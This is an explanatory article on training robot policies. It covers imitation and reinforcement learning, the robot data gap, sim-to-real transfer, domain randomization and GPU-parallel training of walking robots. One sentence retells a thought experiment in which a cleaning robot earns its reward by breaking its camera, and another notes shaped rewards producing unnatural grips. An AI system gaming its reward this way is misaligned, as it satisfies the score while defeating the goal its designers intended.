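# Training general-purpose robots in simulation and the real world: data, compute and the pace of progress

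## How a robot policy is trained, and why data was scarce

In robot learning, engineers train the program that moves a robot instead of writing its motions by hand. Factory robots mostly don't use it. A welding arm on a car line repeats the same path all day, so an engineer can work out that path in advance. A general-purpose robot would have to work in kitchens, warehouses and workshops, where the objects, their positions and the instructions keep changing, and nobody can write out motions for every case. Training avoids this problem but requires large amounts of examples or practice, and until recently roboticists had very little of either.

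### What a policy does

A robot's policy is the trained program, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses at one moment to what it does next. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry and works an espresso machine. Its inputs are images from up to four cameras (one facing forward, one on each wrist, sometimes one at the back), the current angles of the robot's joints, and a written instruction such as "peel vegetables". It outputs 50 commands at a time, which tell the arms where to be at each step. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so one output covers the next second of motion. The robot executes only 15 or 25 of these commands before switching to a new set that the network has computed from newer images, so the plan changes two or three times a second.

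The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) represents a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of a block of future actions $A_t$ given the current observation $o_t$. The policy is probabilistic because most tasks have more than one good solution. For example, a person can reach around a bottle on the left or on the right, but a network that output the average of the two would knock the bottle over.

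### Two ways to learn to hammer

In imitation learning, a person first performs the task, such as driving a nail into a board. The person usually does this by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that a network then receives the recorded images and joint positions for each instant and predicts the next command. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between its prediction and the person's actual command. Roboticists call this simple form of imitation learning behavioral cloning.

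Reinforcement learning (RL) works without a demonstrator. The policy makes an attempt, a formula called the reward function scores it, and training makes the actions behind high scores more probable. The mathematics is closer to imitation than this sounds. In behavioral cloning, each recorded action $a$ in a state $s$ pushes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

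which is the direction that makes the action more likely. The simplest kind of RL uses the same expression, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, but takes the actions from the policy's own attempts and multiplies each push by how well the attempt scored. Imitation copies a person's attempts, and RL copies the better ones among the policy's own.

If no attempt ever scores, RL has nothing to copy. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), when they tried to train a robot hand to hammer a nail into a board. The newsletter Understanding AI still uses their experiment to explain why robots need human examples. The hand, which had five fingers and 24 movable joints, was modeled in a physics simulator. The nail was in a different place on each attempt, friction held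 it with up to 15 newtons, and an attempt counted as a success only when the whole nail was in the board.

They first gave a reward for success alone. The untrained hand moved at random, never drove the nail in, and learned nothing. Next they tried reward shaping, which means paying out points for progress along the way. In a hammering task the hand might earn some for touching the hammer, more for lifting it and more again for bringing it to the nail. With a shaped reward the policy reached a 90 percent success rate after 448 rounds of 200 two-second attempts, or about 50 hours. (These are hours of simulated robot time, what a single real robot would have needed, and not the time the computer took.)

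The researchers then added 25 demonstrations, which a person recorded in virtual reality with a headset and a sensor glove. They went back to rewarding only success, and the policy needed 55 rounds of training, or about six hours.

The team used the demonstrations twice. They first trained a policy by behavioral cloning, and it could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Pure imitation typically fails this way because a small mistake puts the hand in a position that no demonstration covers, the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. (Predicting a block of actions at a time, as π0.7 does, reduces the problem because the policy makes fewer separate decisions.) But a policy that can already pick up the hammer succeeds occasionally, which is enough for RL to start improving it. During RL, the team also kept a term that pulled the policy toward the demonstrations,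 and they shrank its weight by 5 percent each round so that the policy could eventually outperform the demonstrations.

Results on the other tasks were similar. Learning to carry a ball to a target took under six hours instead of 98, and learning to open a latched door took under five instead of 16. Turning a pen in the hand was a partial exception. A reward for success alone did eventually work, after 322 hours, presumably because a hand that already holds a pen will sometimes turn it the right way by accident.

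Shaped rewards also led the hand to grip the hammer in ways no person would, and a policy that had learned to carry one ball failed when the team changed the ball's size or weight. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the reward, because it is hard to turn a person's sense of how to do a task into a formula. Understanding AI partly blames the simulator, whose imperfect friction let a bad grip work. Both explanations could be right, though demonstrations from the same simulator, with the same friction, led to natural grips. The team did not test any of the policies on a physical hand.

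### The recipe that worked for language

Companies also build language models with imitation first and RL second. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate text from a large part of the internet. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training corrects it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

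The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use because it only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training fixes this in two steps. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, then apply RL. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. That prediction becomes the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward directly.

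The second stage can need far less data than the first. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the LIMA project, which turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 example responses. The researchers' explanation was that the model had acquired almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needed only a little help to bring it out. If that carries over to robots, most of the data is needed to give a robot broad experience, and teaching it a particular job could take much less.

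Scaling laws persuaded companies to pay for ever larger pretraining runs. Researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as they add parameters, text or computation, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each doubling of model size or data lowers the error by only a few percent. But the gains are predictable, so a developer can train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate how good a far more expensive model will be before buying the chips.

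The curve keeps falling only if there is new material to train on. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that the web supplied it because almost every newly crawled page contained something the model had not seen, if only a new kind of typo, so larger models kept learning instead of memorizing. Vedder, a co-author of π0.7, expects robot learning to go the same way, with large-scale imitation first and RL in simulation afterwards.

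### Text existed, and records of action did not

Robot developers could not simply do the same, because nobody had already recorded the data they needed. One passage of text yields many training examples, since a developer can cut it off at any point and have the model predict the next word. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text by 2024. They had written it for their own reasons, and it cost the developers of language models almost nothing.

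Training a robot requires video paired with the motor commands for each frame. When the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg surveyed the problem in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), no such collection came close to the scale of the internet, and he estimated the shortfall at about 100,000 years of data. Online video does not fill the gap. A cooking clip shows hands at work but contains no motor commands, and recovering precise three-dimensional finger motion from a flat picture is an unsolved problem. Even perfect tracking would describe a human body, whose joints differ from the robot's.

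The robots already in factories are not much help as a source of training data either. Thousands of them work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and most of it would show the same task, such as a weld, repeated many times.

Developers therefore had to record data specifically for training, which is slow. Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation gives you eight hours of data. Each hour also ties up a robot and a person, and the person usually cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are usable. Robots could instead collect data while doing useful work, but Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that this is a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot has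 to be useful before anyone will deploy it and it needs the data to become useful.

Developers get training data from three sources. The first is simulation, in which a physics program computes the results of a virtual robot's motions. Once someone has built the scene and defined the task, generating more data takes only computation. The second is people, who demonstrate tasks by steering robots remotely or by recording their own work with cameras, gloves or handheld grippers. The third is records of robots' own attempts, including failures, as they practice or do a job.

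Each source of data teaches only part of a skill. In an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a labeled photograph identifies a dirty cup, a teleoperated demonstration shows how to scrub it, and a fumbled grasp followed by a correction teaches recovery. Developers therefore mix sources. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on demonstrations from many kinds of robots, recordings of earlier policies succeeding and failing, video from cameras that people wore, and ordinary images and text from the web. They do not list simulated data, although *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) ranks it as the cheapest and most scalable kind of robot data. They don't explain the omission, but the likely reason is that π0.7 handles objects, and simulation has worked much better for robots that walk than for robots that handle things.

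### Why walking came before handling

Roboticists distinguish locomotion (moving the robot's body around) from manipulation (moving objects). According to Understanding AI, basically every company that builds humanoid robots now teaches them to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Manipulation has had no comparable success, and there are two main explanations.

Contact is one reason manipulation is harder to train in simulation than walking. A walking robot mostly has to deal with the ground and its own body, which its makers have measured, and engineers can train it on thousands of simulated terrains. *Sumo* (Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with manipulation in the open world, where objects differ in size, weight, shape and friction and no training run can cover every combination. Manipulation also leaves less room for error. Grip depends on tiny deformations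 and microscopic roughness, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. According to *ConCent* (2026), training on many random values of weight and friction has limited benefit, because success depends on exactly when and where the surfaces meet and what each touch does to the object.

The other explanation is the difficulty of designing rewards. Much of locomotion is one task with variations, so a single walking reward, suitably adjusted, works for many of them. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) makes this the dividing line between locomotion and manipulation. Hammering, pouring and folding have no such common formula, so each needs its own reward, and a carelessly designed one can encourage the wrong behavior. In a thought experiment that *Deep Learning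 for Physicists* retells, a cleaning robot is rewarded whenever it detects no trash, so it can earn the reward by breaking its camera.

Language models can now draft reward functions, but in April 2026 Zhang and colleagues found that it still took an expert to make one work on a real robot. O’Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, summarizes later work in which coding agents build the simulated scene and write the rewards without demonstrations, but cautions that the policies still have to be shown to work on real robots.

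*DexterityGen* (2025) ranks reward design as a bigger obstacle than the mismatch between simulator and reality, while Goldberg puts the physics first. The answer affects where to spend effort, because simulating friction accurately and deciding how to score a folded shirt are separate problems. Demonstrations on a real robot avoid both, since the physics is real and the person already knows what a good result looks like. This largely explains why, as Zhang and colleagues observe, successful manipulation in the real world has so far come from demonstrations, despite their cost.

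Some researchers think the field gave up on simulation too early. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) argues that simulation's potential for dexterous robot hands is underrated, and attributes the difficulties to specific, fixable flaws in how simulators model contact and motors. Pathak and Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a simulation project at the Allen Institute for AI, both told the newsletter Understanding AI that enough variety in simulation should allow a policy to work in the real world. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less hopeful.

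## 2016 to 2019: the first policies trained in simulation and moved to real robots

In 2016, a team at Google trained real robots through practice, without a simulator. In 2017, a robot hand learned to hammer, but only in simulation.

### Google's room of robot arms

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, had between 6 and 14 robot arms try to pick up household and office objects from bins for two months. People only switched the system on and changed the objects. The arms made about 800,000 attempts, or about 1,300 per arm per day if ten arms ran on a typical day.

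The robots scored their own attempts. After closing its gripper, an arm checked whether the fingers had stopped more than a centimeter apart. That check could miss a thin object, so the arm also dropped whatever it was holding and compared pictures of the bin from before and after the drop. A neural network trained on these scores predicted the chance that a grasp would succeed, given a camera image and a proposed gripper motion. To choose a motion, the robot sampled 64 at random, kept the six that the network rated highest, and sampled 64 more that resembled those six, for a total of three rounds. It repeated this two to five times a second, so it could correct itself when an object moved.

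At first, random motions succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. The team retrained the network four times as data came in, then tested it by having the robot empty a bin of objects it had never seen. With roughly the first eighth of the data, the robot failed on 47.5 percent of its first 30 grasps. With a quarter it failed on 36.7 percent, with half on 25 percent, and with all of it on 17.5 percent. A hand-designed grasping system failed on 50.8 percent. The later training attempts were also longer and more often successful than the early ones, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the whole improvement.

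All this practice taught the arms one skill, picking things up from above off a flat surface. Levine and colleagues did not expect the network to work on shelves or with a very different robot. Each new skill would have taken more arms and more months, and the gripper fingers had already worn down unevenly. A simulated robot doesn't wear out and can practice much faster than real time, so training in simulation would take far less time and equipment, provided that what the robot learned still worked on a real one.

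### How a simulator differs from the world

Often it didn't work. Roboticists call the loss of performance the sim-to-real gap, and it has several sources.

A simulator may use a single friction value for an object, but real friction can vary a lot across the object's surface, as Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues note in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017).

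Motors can also behave differently in simulation than on real robots. The simplest simulated motor instantly delivers whatever turning force the policy commands. On ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, software converts each command into a desired force, then a current, then a voltage. The motor then drives gears, which push on a spring that moves the leg. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that each stage adds delay or distortion.

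Contact and touch are hard to simulate too. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI used a robot hand with soft surfaces and fingers pulled by tendons, but their simulator treated every surface as rigid and turned the joints directly. The hand's fingertip sensors measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, which also changes with temperature and the weather. The team couldn't simulate these readings, so they didn't give them to the policy.

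The last source is appearance. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from simulated images whose appearance never varied. Its average error was 4 degrees on simulated images but 129 degrees on real ones, too large to be useful.

Reinforcement learning tends to make all of this worse, because it also reinforces motions that work only thanks to a flaw in the simulated physics.

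### Measure the robot, or randomize the simulator

The older remedy is system identification: measuring the real robot and tuning the simulator until the two behave alike. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes this as slow and error-prone. System identification also can't help with effects the simulator can't represent, and most simulators at the time couldn't represent the play between gear teeth or gradual wear.

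Rather than try to make the simulator accurate, Tobin and colleagues proposed domain randomization, which varies the simulator so much that the real world should amount to one more variation for the network. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, they gave the objects, table, floor and robot random colors, gradients or checkerboards, moved the camera and lights, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The training images did not look realistic, but the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimeters on 480 real webcam images. Accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Only the vision was learned in simulation. Ordinary motion-planning software used the estimated positions to work out the robot's movements, and a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

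Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to physics and trained a whole policy that way. A robot arm had to push a puck across a table to a target. At the start of each simulated attempt, the computer drew new values for 95 parameters, among them the mass of every part of the arm, the height of the table, and a puck friction anywhere from 0.1 to 5. Write $\mu$ for one such set of values and $\rho$ for the distribution it comes from. Ordinary RL looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward in one simulator. With domain randomization, the policy has to do well on average over all of them:

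$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi,\mu)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ collects per attempt in a simulator with physics $\mu$, and the expectation averages $J$ over $\mu$.

For example, suppose a robot carries a box on a flat tray, and only the friction coefficient $\mu$ between them is unknown. If the robot accelerates at $x$ times the acceleration of gravity, the box stays put when $x \le \mu$ and slides off otherwise. A delivery earns $x$ points, because faster is better, and a dropped box loses 1 point. The real $\mu$ is 0.5, so the best possible score is 0.5, but the engineer doesn't know that.

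If the engineer guesses 0.6 and trains in that one simulator, the policy accelerates at 0.6 and drops every real box. If the engineer instead draws friction evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected score is

$$x\,P(\mu\ge x)-P(\mu<x),$$

which is highest at $x=0.4$. The robot never drops a box and gets 80 percent of the best possible score. Now suppose the engineer wants to be safe and draws from 0.1 to 0.9. The best choice falls to $x=0.1$. The acceleration that suits the real tray, 0.5, would drop the box in half of the simulators and score $0.5\times0.5-0.5=-0.25$. So the policy works on the real robot, but at a fifth of the acceleration it could have used. (The penalty matters here. If dropping a box cost nothing, the best choice over the wide range would be to gamble on 0.45.)

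This assumes that the policy must choose one acceleration. A policy without memory does, because the tray looks the same whatever the friction is. A policy with memory can start gently, speed up until the box begins to creep, and then stay just below that point. It ends up near 0.5 even though it trained on the wide range.

Peng and colleagues gave their policy this ability with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. The network did not receive the friction as an input. An alternative is to train a separate module that estimates the friction and passes it to the policy, but then researchers have to decide in advance which quantities to estimate.

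On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89 percent of 28 trials, and a policy without memory succeeded in 67 percent of 12. A memoryless policy trained without randomization failed all 10 trials. With samples this small, luck could explain some of the difference between 67 and 89 percent, but it probably doesn't explain the 10 failures. The team also retrained the policy with one factor held fixed each time. Success fell to 48 percent with fixed friction, to 29 percent with a fixed delay between actions and to 25 percent without sensor noise, so friction was not the largest problem on this task. When they stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the original policy still succeeded 91 percent of the time.

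### Learning a model of the motors

A narrower range would also have helped the robot with the tray, and better measurement makes a narrower range possible. Hwangbo and colleagues say that identification is cumbersome and often impossible, while randomization can reduce performance, so in practice people combine them. They developed an easier way to measure the motors, the part of the robot that is hardest to model.

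The researchers first modeled ANYmal's motors in the usual way, with a set of equations, and spent more than a week tuning them. They then trained a walking policy in a simulator that used those equations, and the real robot fell on its first step. It also fell when they trained the policy with ideal simulated motors that had no delay.

Next they had the real robot move its feet up and down in waves of varying size and speed while people pushed it around. In under four minutes, the 12 identical motors produced more than a million measurements. The team trained a small neural network on this data to predict each joint's turning force from the joint's speed and the distance between its actual and commanded position, both now and over the previous 0.02 seconds. On walking data it had not trained on, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-meters, compared with 5.74 for the ideal motor model.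 The team put this network in the simulator and used ordinary physics equations for the rest of the body, because rigid metal parts on good bearings behave much as the equations predict. They still randomized what they were unsure of, such as the mass of each part, by up to 15 percent.

The walking policy trained for nine days of simulated time, which took four hours on a desktop computer with one graphics chip. On the real ANYmal robot, it followed speed commands more accurately than the best hand-designed controller and used less power. A second policy ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25 percent above the robot's previous record. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested, including nearly upside down. It trained for 79 simulated days, which took 11 hours to compute.

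Developers still combine the two methods. According to the newsletter article *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), makers of humanoid robots randomize the simulator broadly, then correct it with a few minutes of data from the real robot.

### OpenAI's robot hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI relied more heavily on randomization and memory, and they chose a much harder task. They used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The hand held a block on its palm and had to turn it to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 orientations in a row. The reward rose as the block got closer to the requested orientation, with 5 extra points for each success and a loss of 20 for a drop.

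The policy learned without human demonstrations, on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics chips that together simulated about two years of experience per hour. In a single fixed simulator, it learned the task in about 3 simulated years, or 1.5 hours of computing. With every randomization switched on, it needed about 100 years, or 50 hours, so almost all of the training went into coping with variations in the physics.

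Randomization improved performance on the real hand. The fully randomized policy achieved a median of 13 consecutive rotations, compared with 0 without any randomization and 2 when the team left out only the physics randomization. A policy without memory had a median of 3. Performance on the real hand still fell well short of simulation, where the fully randomized policy reached the maximum of 50. Its results on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50 rotations across ten trials, and the hand kept breaking.

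When Akkaya and colleagues later reran the 2018 policy, the median fell from 13 to 2. By then the team had modified both the hand and the simulator, so the randomization ranges, which had taken months to tune manually, presumably no longer fit.

Their solution was automatic domain randomization, in which the computer sets the ranges. Training starts in one simulator with values measured from the real hand. Every so often, the algorithm picks one parameter, such as the size of the cube, and sets it to the upper or lower edge of its current range while the others vary as usual. If the policy does well enough there on average, that edge moves outward by a fixed step. If the policy does badly, the edge moves back in. The task therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared. (On Earth it is 9.8.)

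The researchers expected this to force the policy to adapt, because a network of limited size can't memorize a separate solution for every possible world and has to infer which one it is in. On the block task, a policy trained this way for about 14 days scored a median of 11.5 on the real hand, compared with 1 for a policy trained for as long on the old hand-tuned ranges. A version trained at larger scale for much longer reached 42.

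They then moved on to a Rubik's cube. Existing software can easily work out how to solve one, so the policy only had to carry out the solution one-handed, using two kinds of step: turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The team trained it for several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the researchers kept changing the simulator and the network during training.

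The researchers tested the policies on one official competition scramble, which takes 43 steps. Of these, 26 are quarter turns of a face, the most that any position needs, and almost every position needs fewer. To save labor, they had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | How the system read the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
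| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-tuned ranges, 2 weeks | sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same best policy | cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy solved a fully scrambled cube in two of ten tries, and only when the cube had sensors that tracked its own state. It never succeeded with cameras alone, even though the team had cut a corner off each center sticker to make the faces easier to read. The policy could still turn faces and flip the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, although they did not measure how much its performance dropped.

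Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy was adapting. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later flips about 4. When they erased its memory partway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. They also trained a small second network to predict the cube's size and weight from the policy's internal state, although the policy had not been trained to track either. After the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds, this network predicted with more than 80 percent accuracy whether the cube was larger than average. Its predictions of weight were little better than chance, probably because weight matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

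### One policy, one task

Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote that their results went against a common belief that RL couldn't solve complex robotics problems in the real world. Their claim seems fair, because RL on real robots had until then mostly produced simple behaviors, while the impressive behaviors it had produced in simulation had stayed in simulation. By the end of 2019 there was good evidence that a policy could learn entirely in an inaccurate simulator and then run a real machine with no further training.

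The evidence for generality was much weaker. Andrychowicz and colleagues had to train the policy further when they gave the hand an eight-sided prism instead of a block, and it managed a median of 5 rotations. With a ball, they never got more than a few. ANYmal needed separate networks for following commands, running fast and getting up, which Hwangbo and colleagues listed as a limitation. Each behavior needed its own reward, which took about two days to tune for walking and a week for getting up safely. None of these policies could take an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and adding a task required more training in simulation.

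Turning objects in the hand is still difficult. In January 2026, *Closing the Reality Gap* reported a policy that moved from simulation to a real hand without further training, but the policy was limited to turning a cube around one axis because the hand had fewer joints than a human one. In August, *DexMani* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 57.5 percent on one robot hand, higher than those of the methods it was compared with. The tests covered several kinds of hand and objects that the policy had not trained on, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. Developers have since started using randomization for other kinds of object handling.

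The amount of computing required was an easier problem. OpenAI ran its simulations on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores and used graphics chips mainly to update the neural network and draw images. Over the next two years, developers moved the physics calculations onto graphics chips too.

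## 2019 to 2026: thousands of simulated robots on one chip

A fast simulator did not guarantee fast training. The simulator that Hwangbo and colleagues built for ANYmal could run about a thousand times faster than real time on a desktop computer, but their walking policy took four hours to practice for nine simulated days, only 54 times faster than real time. Most of those four hours presumably went into running and updating the neural network and moving data between it and the simulator.

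### Putting everything on one chip

At the time, an ordinary processor usually calculated the physics, the sensor readings and the reward. The computer then copied the results to a graphics chip, where the policy chose the next actions, and copied the actions back. This happened at every control step, often 50 times per simulated second. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that the copying can take up to 50 times as long as the graphics chip's own calculation. Ordinary processors also limit how many robots can be simulated at once. In the simplest setup, a 64-core processor can handle up to 128, according to *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021). Simulating many more takes a cluster like OpenAI's.

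A graphics chip does thousands of similar calculations in parallel, which suits simulating thousands of copies of the same robot. Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA had moved the physics calculations onto graphics chips by 2018, but their software still copied the results back to the computer's main processor to work out sensor readings and rewards. Isaac Gym, which NVIDIA released in 2021, removed that step by keeping the results in the graphics chip's memory, where the neural network reads them. A simulated humanoid learned to run in under four minutes on one A100, a data-center chip, about four times faster than in the 2018 work.

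Makoviychuk and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's cube-turning task in simulation. Their policy with memory reached 37 rotations in a row after about six hours of training on one A100 chip. OpenAI had used a cluster, and they put its time for the same task at 17 hours.

Developers usually report speed in control steps per second, added up over all the copies of the robot. Suppose the copies take 100,000 steps a second between them, and a robot takes 50 steps in each simulated second. Then

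$$\frac{100{,}000 \text{ steps per second}}{50 \text{ steps per simulated second}} = 2{,}000,$$

so training runs at 2,000 times real time, and one hour of computing gives 2,000 hours, or 83 days, of practice. Isaac Gym reached about 200,000 steps a second with the humanoid and 150,000 with the robot hand.

### The training loop

Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train ANYmal to walk over stairs, slopes and obstacles, and developers still use their training loop. For example, *Push the Limit* (2026) describes a full-size humanoid that learned to sprint with their version of the training algorithm and then ran in the real world without further training.

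The simulator holds 4,096 copies of the robot. All run the same policy, but each has its own ground friction and random command, such as walking forward at a certain speed. At each control step, the policy receives the joint angles and speeds, the motion and tilt of the body, its own last action, and the height of the ground at 108 points around the robot. It outputs a target angle for each joint. The reward has nine terms. The main ones reward following the command, and others penalize jerky motion, high motor forces and leg collisions.

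After 24 control steps, or 0.48 simulated seconds, the copies have together produced 98,304 steps of experience, which the computer uses to update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how much each update can change the policy. The computer then discards the data, and the robots continue under the new policy from wherever they were. Training repeats this cycle 1,500 times.

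Half a second is often too short to show whether a bad step leads to a fall, so a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward a robot will collect from its current state onward. "Better than expected" means better than the critic predicted. The simulator ends each attempt after 20 seconds, and without a correction the critic would be trained as if the robot had failed and could earn no more reward. When time runs out, the computer therefore adds the critic's own prediction of the future reward. This correction raised the policy's total reward by 10 to 20 percent.

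Each copy practices for just 12 simulated minutes, but together they accumulate 34 days of simulated practice. The run took under 20 minutes on one workstation chip, an RTX A6000, or about 2,500 times real time.

Adding more robots helps only up to a point. The amount of data per update is

$$B = n_{\text{robots}} \times n_{\text{steps}}.$$

If $B$ is too small, the updates are noisy, and if it is too large, the data gets repetitive and the extra simulation is wasted. With $B$ fixed, more robots means fewer steps for each. The algorithm learned poorly with fewer than about 25 steps per robot, because the data must include an action and some of its consequences. Rudin and colleagues found that 2,048 to 4,096 robots, with 100,000 to 200,000 steps per update, gave the best balance.

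The robots also need ground that suits their ability, because training works badly if it starts on the hardest terrain. The team built one large landscape of eight-meter square tiles, arranged by terrain type and difficulty. Stair steps, for example, ranged from 5 to 20 centimeters high. Each robot starts in the middle of a tile. If it walks off the edge, its next attempt is on a harder tile. If it covers less than half the commanded distance, it goes back to an easier one. Robots that beat the hardest level go to a random level, so that the policy keeps its skill on easier ground. After 500 updates the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, and after 1,000 they had reached the hardest level of every terrain.

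In simulation, the finished policy climbed 20-centimeter steps nearly every time. The real robot also walked up and down stairs, but errors in the ground map it built from laser scans made it less reliable, so the team capped its speed at 0.6 meters per second. Earlier policies for rough ground took 12 hours to train without a view of the terrain and 82 to 120 hours with one.

### Teacher and student

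A simulator contains facts that a real robot can't measure directly, such as the exact shape of the ground and how each foot touches it. Developers call this privileged information. A policy that uses it learns quickly but can't run on a real robot. To run on one, a policy has to rely on realistic sensors, so it must learn to interpret poor data and to walk at the same time. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) notes that earlier attempts to learn to walk on rough terrain directly had failed to converge in a reasonable time.

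*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a way to separate the two problems. The researchers first used RL to train a teacher policy that had full information about the terrain and the robot's contact with it. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher's actions using only a stream of readings from sensors inside the robot's body, with no cameras. A single reading contains little information about the ground, but a series can contain more. For example, if a leg stops moving earlier than it should, there is probably a step under it. The student policy then controlled real four-legged robots with no further training.

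The student learns by imitation, so its errors could compound, as the hammering policy's did. The usual solution is to let the student control the simulated robot and record what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches. This is easy in a simulator because the teacher is a program that can choose actions for millions of situations.

The method works less well when the teacher's best action depends on something the student can't work out. Mittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Isaac Lab*, call this an information gap and say it is worst when something blocks the camera's view. If a cup is behind a box, for example, the teacher knows where it is and reaches straight for it, so a student that copies the teacher never learns to look behind the box. Some policies trained directly from camera images have learned to search. Another option is to give the privileged information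 only to the critic, which the robot doesn't need after training. Makoviychuk and colleagues did this with two of their robot hands.

### Humanoids: from hours to minutes

Humanoids are harder to train than four-legged robots because they have more joints and fall more easily. Heavily randomizing the simulator also slows learning, so training them still took hours.

PPO is part of the reason, because it throws away each batch of data after one update. Other algorithms keep old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. This works because a record of how the simulated physics responded to an action stays accurate when the policy changes. Roboticists had mostly avoided these algorithms because they were slow and unstable. The algorithms' critic networks learn partly from their own predictions, so errors can build up.

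*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) sped up the learning algorithm TD3 by running many simulated robots in parallel and using very large batches. It solved a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours on one A100. Earlier algorithms had failed on many tasks in the same benchmark after 48 hours. A policy trained with FastTD3 also ran on a real Booster T1 humanoid, but it controlled only 12 joints, with the arms and waist fixed. In December, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to all the joints of the T1 and of another humanoid, the Unitree G1. Training took 15 minutes on an RTX 4090, a chip for gaming computers.

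The ground in that test was fairly easy. Its height varies by only a few centimeters, according to *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), which used the same training task. Stairs take much longer to learn. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, compared with three hours for PPO. Training it to climb real 15-centimeter stairs without cameras took about four hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO.

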